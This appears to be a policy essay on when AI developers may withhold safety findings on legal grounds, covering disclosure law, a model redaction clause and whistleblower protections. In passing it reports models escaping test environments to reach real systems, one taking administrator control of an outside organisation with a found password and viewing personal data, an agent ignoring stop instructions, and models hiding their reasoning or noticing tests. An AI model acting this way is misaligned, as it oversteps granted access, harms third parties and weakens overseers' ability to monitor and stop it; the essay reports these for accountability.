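A company that withholds a safety finding "for legal reasons" may mean that publishing it would break the law, or that someone could use it against the company in court. A law that forbids publication is a strong reason to withhold a finding, but the risk of losing a lawsuit is a weak one because almost any bad result could help somebody sue.

### When publication would break the law

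Several kinds of law can forbid a company from publishing part of a finding. Privacy law may protect the people whose data a model exposed. A judge may have sealed a document, or a government may have classified it. The company may also owe confidentiality to a customer or testing partner.

Legal bars on disclosure are usually narrow. A privacy law may stop a company from naming a person whose records its model read, but it seldom stops the company from reporting that the model read someone's records. Contracts need more scrutiny, because a company that promises a partner total secrecy creates its own legal bar. It can avoid this by writing an exception for safety findings into the contract.

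SB 53 follows the same distinction. It allows redactions that are necessary to comply with other laws, but it does not list avoiding liability as a ground for redaction. A company also cannot refuse to file a required incident report because the report would incriminate it, since the US constitutional right against self-incrimination does not cover corporations.

Voluntary policies can be looser. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists legal compliance, including with third-party contracts, as one of four reasons for redacting a risk report. But it introduces the list with "include but are not limited to", so Anthropic could withhold a finding because of a lawsuit without breaking its policy.

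### Why the risk of a lawsuit is a weak reason

Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests and its model fails three, any of which a claimant could use. If the company may withhold whatever would help a claimant, it will publish only the 17 passes, and readers will think the model passed every test.

Withholding a finding also protects the company less than it might expect. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a claimant will often get the finding anyway. The judge may then order both sides to keep it confidential, so the public still wouldn't learn of it.

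Companies have one fair complaint about a duty to publish findings. It could discourage testing, because a developer that tests thoroughly produces more evidence against itself than one that barely tests. But lawmakers can limit how courts use a finding without hiding it from the public. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on aircraft accidents, and federal law bars claimants from using those reports in suits for damages, though they can still use the investigators' factual accounts.

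### What lawyer-client privilege covers

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice out of court, but it doesn't cover the underlying facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected employees' answers to a company lawyer's questions about suspicious foreign payments, but said the government could ask the same employees what had happened. If an engineer tells a company lawyer that a filter failed, privilege covers that conversation, but the government can still ask the engineer whether the filter failed.

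A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. It generally doesn't protect documents that the company would have written anyway. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, partly because the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and had shared the report widely. An AI company that routinely tests its models would have the same difficulty protecting the results if it began to run the tests through a law firm.

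Trying to preserve these protections can make safety work worse. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that companies had less to learn from because lawyers often told investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, in case a claimant obtained the document.

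Sharing a lawyer's advice with outsiders can end its attorney-client privilege, which is a good reason to keep a legal memo from an evaluator. Anthropic's policy allows this by letting the company redact an outside reviewer's copy to "maintain our legal rights", though Anthropic expects to do so rarely and not merely because something is sensitive. Test logs are not legal advice, so privilege does not justify withholding them.

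### Pending investigations

The FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. Each was more than 50 pages long and sought records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, which relays an Axios report. The commission was examining whether the companies had taken reasonable precautions and whether they had misled consumers. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

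An FTC investigation does not normally stop a company from publishing its own findings, because the confidentiality rules restrict only what the commission may disclose. The company must preserve relevant records, and its lawyers may reasonably want a few days to check a report for errors, since a false statement could become part of the case. A company that says it "cannot comment" on its test results because of an investigation has probably chosen not to comment.

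### A safety policy as evidence of negligence

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in such cases, because American courts ask what precautions were reasonable as well as what was customary. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

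Their argument concerns shared standards, such as NIST's risk management framework, but a company's own rules can matter too. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider a police department's own safety rules when deciding whether an officer had driven carefully. Such rules do not settle a case, because an organisation may ask more of itself than reasonable care requires. Virginia's courts have traditionally excluded them for that reason.

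Suppose a developer promises in its safety policy to run a $2 million test before each release, then skips it. If the test would have reduced the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point, it would have prevented $5 million of harm on average. A claimant can use the policy to show that the developer knew about the danger and thought the test was practical.

If the promise is also in the developer's SB 53 framework, a California claimant might argue that the developer should be presumed negligent for breaking it. In California, breaking a safety law can create that presumption if it causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. This would be separate from the fines for breaching a framework.

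Publishing can also help a company's defence. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear security research, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good risk management records can significantly reduce a company's liability. Nuclear plants are only a rough guide to AI companies, but a developer that found a flaw, recorded it and fixed it will look more careful than one with no records. Courts also generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so a company need not hide a fix.

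### Disclosure to investors

Securities law gives companies a reason to disclose bad news. A company selling shares to the public must describe the main risks in a prospectus. If the prospectus contains a materially false statement or misleading omission, investors can sue, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Listed companies often have legal protection for their forecasts, but it does not apply to a company's first sale of shares to the public.

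Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company warns of claims for negligence, defective products and failure to warn, and acknowledges that courts have not yet settled whether an AI system is a product or a service.

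Some of the warnings could help a claimant. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that an earlier draft said models' awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A company worried only about lawsuits over its models would rather not put that in writing.

The filing also describes past incidents in which four models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls these failures previously undisclosed. Some of this may have been new detail about known incidents, because Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches.

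A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possible risk. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and the company kept quiet for months. During that time its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a shareholder lawsuit over the omission proceed, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

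But securities law protects investors, who may care about a finding only if it affects the share price. It also allows companies to give vague warnings. The State of AI argued that a candid prospectus would give evidence to every claimant's lawyer, which gives companies a reason to write cautiously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Anyone judging a model's safety will therefore learn more from the specific incidents in a prospectus than from its general warnings, and will still need the company's safety reports.

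### Schemes that trade protection for candour

Other industries offer legal protection to people or firms that report their own safety problems.

| Scheme | What it protects | What it does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | The reporter's identity; freedom from a fine or suspension for an accidental violation reported within ten days | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations |
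| Patient-safety work product | Reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a registered patient safety organisation | Medical records, and information the hospital keeps for other purposes |
| State environmental-audit privileges | A firm's internal audit reports; in some states, freedom from penalties for violations it reports and fixes | Data that the law requires firms to collect or report; fraud; violations left unfixed |

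NASA has run the aviation scheme for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. It removes names from the reports before publishing many of the reports in a database. It has received more than two million reports, though that doesn't show how many people would have reported without protection. Michal Tamuz found in 1987 that reports increased after the FAA began using computers to detect aircraft flying too close together. Pilots and controllers apparently had more reason to seek protection once they expected to be caught.

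The aviation scheme limits penalties from the regulator but does not limit lawsuits by victims. Airlines run similar reporting programmes for their own staff, and courts have disagreed about whether the reports are privileged. After a Comair crash in Kentucky killed 49 people in 2006, a federal court ruled that claimants could obtain such reports.

Congress created a stronger privilege for hospitals in 2005. A 2019 study by the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. These findings don't show whether hospital staff report more. An earlier study by the same office found that hospitals' reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients, though its data came from 2008, when the scheme had barely begun. Staff often did not realise that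 an event was reportable. Legal protection does little about that problem, which clearer definitions could reduce.

The evidence for environmental-audit privileges is weaker. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures compared states with and without such laws and found no clear effect on how much firms audited themselves. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a federal programme that reduces penalties for firms that disclose violations. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they received immunity for what they disclosed.

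These studies suggest that lower penalties encourage reporting most when a company expects someone to discover the problem anyway. They give little support for letting companies keep their findings secret. Anonymity would also work less well for AI than for aviation, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one filed a report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for good-faith safety research and audits if auditors follow established practice. It adds that this protection should not create a "liability gap", where people harmed by a model have nobody to sue. A legislature could avoid that gap by reducing fines for companies that report promptly while leaving victims' claims intact.

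### A narrow carve-out

A company could put this clause in its safety policy or in its contracts with evaluators. The clause covers only withholding findings on legal grounds, so trade secrets and details that would help attackers need their own rules.

> We may remove information from a safety report on legal grounds only if publishing it would (a) break a law or court order; (b) identify a person or organisation that our model affected, without their consent; (c) break a confidence that we owe to someone else under a contract we signed before we knew of the finding; or (d) reveal our lawyers' advice or their preparation for a case. The chance that a finding will help someone sue, investigate or penalise us is not a ground. We must show that a listed ground applies and that we have removed no more than it requires. We will mark each removal in the text and state the ground and the type of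 information. We will restore the information after 90 days unless we publish a new justification. Within five working days of removing anything, we will give the regulator the full finding, unless the law forbids it. If the regulator, an evaluator or an affected person disputes a removal, an independent lawyer acceptable to us and to our evaluator will decide within ten working days. We will follow the decision unless a court orders otherwise.

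The full finding includes the facts but not the lawyers' advice about them, so the company can send it to the regulator without giving up privilege. The independent lawyer can usually settle a dispute over privilege from a description of the document, as courts often do.

Companies may object most to the duty to inform the regulator, because the regulator may also be suing them. California's attorney general, for example, enforces SB 53 and is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. But he can demand relevant findings in the lawsuit anyway, so the clause mainly means he gets them sooner.

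| Term | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Model clause |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Four examples, with others allowed | Four, with no others |
| Explanation | A brief justification where possible | The company must show that the ground applies |
| Time limit | None | 90 days, unless the company justifies an extension |
| Note of removal | Every redaction | Every removal, with its ground and type |
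| Regulator | No duty to send the full text | Receives the full finding |
| Disputes | Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement | An independent lawyer decides |

Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the policy's automated-research threshold and the redactions would stop a reader from meaningfully assessing the report's conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of any risk report, but that review may be private. The model clause applies to every removal on legal grounds.

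### Three test cases

The first case is an incident that affects a named third party. Anthropic's prospectus describes one close to this. An early version of a model could not complete a test task. It found a stored password, took administrator control of an outside organisation's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic did not name the parties in the filing, and said it had notified everyone affected.

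Under the clause, the company could remove the names of the person and the organisation, and any other identifying details. It would still have to publish what the model did, how long it took, and what had gone wrong with the test, which would help readers judge the cause for themselves. Nathan Calvin of Encode, in criticism relayed by thezvi, says Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from that claim. A company facing legal claims may prefer whichever explanation makes its product look less defective.

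Next, suppose customers are suing a developer because its AI agent deleted their files. The developer then runs 200 tests and finds that in eight of them, or 4%, the agent ignored an instruction to stop. It also asks its lawyers how the result affects the case. The developer can withhold the lawyers' answer but must publish the 4% figure, even though the customers will quote it in court. If the judge had ordered both sides to keep the result confidential, the developer could withhold it under ground (a). It would have to mark the gap and should ask the judge for permission to publish. It could not keep withholding the result after the order ended.

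Finally, suppose a developer aimed to stop 99% of dangerous requests, released a model before testing finished, and then learned that its safeguards stopped only 93%. No law forbids publishing this figure, and it identifies nobody. The developer would have to report it, however embarrassing, and could add that it has since improved the safeguards. If the developer claimed ground (d) because its lawyers had commissioned the test, the independent lawyer should ask whether it would have run the test without any prospect of a lawsuit. The answer is almost certainly yes, because the developer needed to know whether it had met its own target.

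## Protecting employees who report a breach

If a developer hides a missed safety target or a skipped test, its employees may be the only people who know. Most of them have signed confidentiality agreements. Several laws let them report a breach anyway, but they protect reports to managers and officials far better than statements to the public. Some of these laws cover only certain staff or certain dangers.

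An employee should first check which document contains the broken promise. If the promise is in the company's SB 53 framework, the employee can report the breach as a violation of law. If it is only in a voluntary policy, the employee usually has to show either that the breach creates a serious danger or that the company has lied about keeping the promise.

### Four places to report

Employees usually report first through the company's internal channel. Kodama and Chen quote the provisions that SB 53 added to California's Labor Code, which require large developers to let "covered employees" report anonymously and to update them monthly on the investigation. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Confidentiality rules seldom obstruct an internal report, because the information stays inside the company. However, an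 anonymous reporter may still be identified if, for example, only six people knew that a test was skipped.

The employee can then go to the board. SB 53 requires large developers to share internal reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in the report. A quarter is too long to wait if the model ships next week, so the employee may need to write to a director personally. SB 53 protects reports to "a person with authority over" the employee but does not mention directors, so it is safer to send the report to a manager as well.

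SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general or a federal authority. They need reasonable cause to believe, even if mistakenly, that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An older provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects all California employees who report a suspected violation of any law to any government agency.

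An employee who sues over retaliation under either provision must show that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Neither provision protects an employee who goes to the press. An employee can still express a general opinion without revealing anything confidential, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI.

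Employees do not always have to follow this order. California and the EU let them go straight to an official, which makes sense if managers might destroy the evidence. Kodama and Chen suggest consulting a lawyer even before using an internal channel.

### What each law covers

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Does it protect public statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California staff responsible for safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | No |
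| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All California employees | A suspected violation of any law | No |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | No |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Any individual | A suspected violation of law | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and others | A breach of the AI Act | Under strict conditions |

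SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is so high that its protection for reporting dangers would not cover an employee who expected a model to kill ten people. New York's law has no such threshold, but it generally expects employees to try to tell their employer before telling an official.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its protections. An engineer who runs the release software may learn of a skipped test but not qualify, because they aren't responsible for safety risks. Section 1102.5 still protects that engineer for reporting a violation, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

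Section 1102.5 also has an exception for employers who act against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. The text of SB 53's ban on silencing covered employees has no such exception. A release engineer who sends proprietary code to the attorney general therefore takes a larger risk than a safety researcher who sends the same code.

Securities law offers another route if a company has misled investors. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule prohibits companies from imposing agreements that impede people from reporting to the commission. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an internal complaint alone is not enough.

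### Immunity for disclosing a trade secret

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing under seal.

Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee it failed to notify, but it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the act.

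The immunity has three important limits. It covers only reports of a suspected violation of the law, so reporting a dangerous but lawful decision does not qualify. It does not stop the company from firing the employee, who needs one of the other laws for protection against that. And it does not excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence.

An employee may also have to prove their purpose in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case early because it could not yet tell what he had taken or how he meant to use it. Taking as little as possible and recording the reason can therefore help an employee show their purpose.

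### The EU directive

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who report to their company or directly to an authority, and the European AI Office has an online tool for reports. A person is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. The directive also treats a qualifying disclosure of a trade secret as lawful.

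The directive also protects some public statements. The person must normally have reported to an authority first and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in justified cases. They can make the statement sooner if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

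These rights work through national laws, and Kodama and Chen describe them as protecting employees whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in Dublin would normally qualify, but one in San Francisco would not. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice promise more broadly not to retaliate against "any person" who gives competent authorities work-related information about systemic risks. That promise could cover a contractor in California, but the contractor would have trouble enforcing it in an American court.

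### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his equity at nearly $2 million. After press coverage in May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

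In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
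- create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. This made the letter more moderate than its title suggests, but its last request would still have let an employee publish a secret if everyone they reported it to had ignored it.

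Companies met some of these requests. OpenAI later published its internal policy on raising concerns. In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses existed. SB 53 then required large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. No American law has adopted the request about going public.

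### Federal bills

As of December 2026, Congress has not enacted a whistleblower law for AI employees. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees, contractors and former staff who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this standard is much broader than California's, and note that it has existed in federal whistleblower law for decades.

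An employee who won a case under the bill would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and damages. They would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue if it made no decision within 180 days. A company could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

The bill protects reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. The only legal violations it covers are violations of federal law, so an employee reporting that a company had broken its SB 53 framework would have to show that the company was failing to respond to a danger.

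Sayidali and colleagues identify three other gaps. The bill would make a silencing agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but, unlike the SEC rule, would not penalise a company for imposing one. It leaves out unpaid testers and academics. It also leaves unclear whether taking back equity counts as retaliation. The bill forbids discrimination in "post-employment" terms, which could cover equity, but an employee with $2 million at stake would want more certainty.

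In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in late November, so it was unclear whether the amendment would pass. If neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment passes before the current Congress ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections in the next Congress.

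### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, syndicated in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had worked on whether people can monitor AI models' reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He talked to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni was promoting an agreement among companies not to build models that hide their reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, he shared a version without company secrets with him.

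On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that three safety researchers it had fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI later said that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the firings.

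The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

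Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the researchers after investigating how they handled information, and that some of them used Signal. They disagree about whether anyone mishandled information and about OpenAI's motive. The public does not know what information OpenAI thinks they mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. The dispute is harder to settle because the disappearing messages may have contained evidence for either side.

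thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observed that most outside commentators believed the researchers, given OpenAI's record. In 2024 the company had reportedly fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information, while he maintained that the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. That history is a reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it does not show what happened in 2026. thezvi also accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining a dismissal.

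### Whether the law would have covered them

No existing law clearly protected the researchers' conversations with outside evaluators. METR and Redwood are private organisations, so they are not among the recipients that SB 53 or section 1102.5 lists. The federal trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures to officials and lawyers. Grassley's bill would not have changed this.

The researchers would have a better argument based on what they told their own superiors. If they worked in California, their jobs probably made them covered employees under SB 53. They would have to show that they had reasonable cause to believe OpenAI's activities posed a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, and that reporting it contributed to their dismissal. A general warning about opaque AI designs might not be specific enough. Grassley's bill would make their case easier because, unlike SB 53, it sets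 no minimum number of deaths.

If the fired employees met SB 53's test, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway, and would probably have to disclose what it thinks they did. No public evidence shows that any of them had reported a violation to an official, which would have been the safest kind of report.

An employee who works with an evaluator therefore depends mainly on the company's permission. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody had to guess. A company could do this with a short rule:

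> Staff may discuss any safety matter with our embedded evaluators on approved channels, except those in the categories listed in the evaluators' contract. We will not discipline anyone for a good-faith mistake about those categories. If we dismiss someone for sharing information with an evaluator, we will tell them in writing what they shared and which rule they broke.

The written reason, which would not have to be public, would let the employee contest the decision and help the company show colleagues that it had not punished dissent. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties.

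### An example: the skipped test

Suppose a California developer promises in its SB 53 framework that a separate team will test its bioweapon filter for ten days before each release. The developer releases Model M on Monday 7 June 2027. On Wednesday, a release engineer finds that the company's software marked the test as passed, although nobody ran the test. The proof is three lines in a 400-line script. The rest of the script contains proprietary details of how the filter works.

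The employee should write a dated note of what she saw, including the script's location and version number. She should not copy the script to her own computer, because the company's repository keeps every version and an investigator can demand the right one. If she thinks someone might delete it, she should ask a lawyer before copying anything.

| Recipient | What she can send | What she should leave out |
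|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal channel | All the facts, with a link to the script | Copies outside company systems |
| A director | A one-page account and the company's response so far | Code the director does not need |
| Her lawyer | The account and, if the lawyer needs them, the three lines | The rest of the script, model weights, customer data |
| California's attorney general | The account, the broken promise, and the script's location and version | Code, unless her lawyer advises sending the three lines |
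| An embedded evaluator | Whatever company rules allow her to discuss | Anything those rules exclude |
| The press | General opinions and facts that are already public | The code and the unpublished finding |

As a release engineer, she may not be a covered employee, so she should assume that she has only section 1102.5 and its trade-secret exception. Her first report to the attorney general can describe the proof without including it:

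> I work for a frontier developer in California. Its published safety framework promises a ten-day test of its bioweapon filter before each release. The company released Model M on 7 June 2027. Its records mark the test as passed, but I can't find a log of it, and the release script contains an instruction to skip it. I have not attached the script because it contains proprietary code, but I can tell you where it is. I reported this internally on 9 June and have received no explanation. I am sending this in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law.

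The last sentence follows the wording of the trade-secret immunity in case the company argues that the description itself reveals a secret. If the missing test left people in immediate danger, she should send the report the same day without waiting for an internal answer.

If the promise were only in the company's voluntary policy, she could still report as false or misleading any published claim that the test took place.

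An engineer in Dublin would have another option if skipping the test also breached the AI Act. She could report it to the European AI Office on 16 June and normally go public if the office had taken no appropriate action by 16 September. If the office had good reason to need six months, she would have to wait until 16 December. Even then, she should publish only what people need to understand the breach, which would not include the filter's code.
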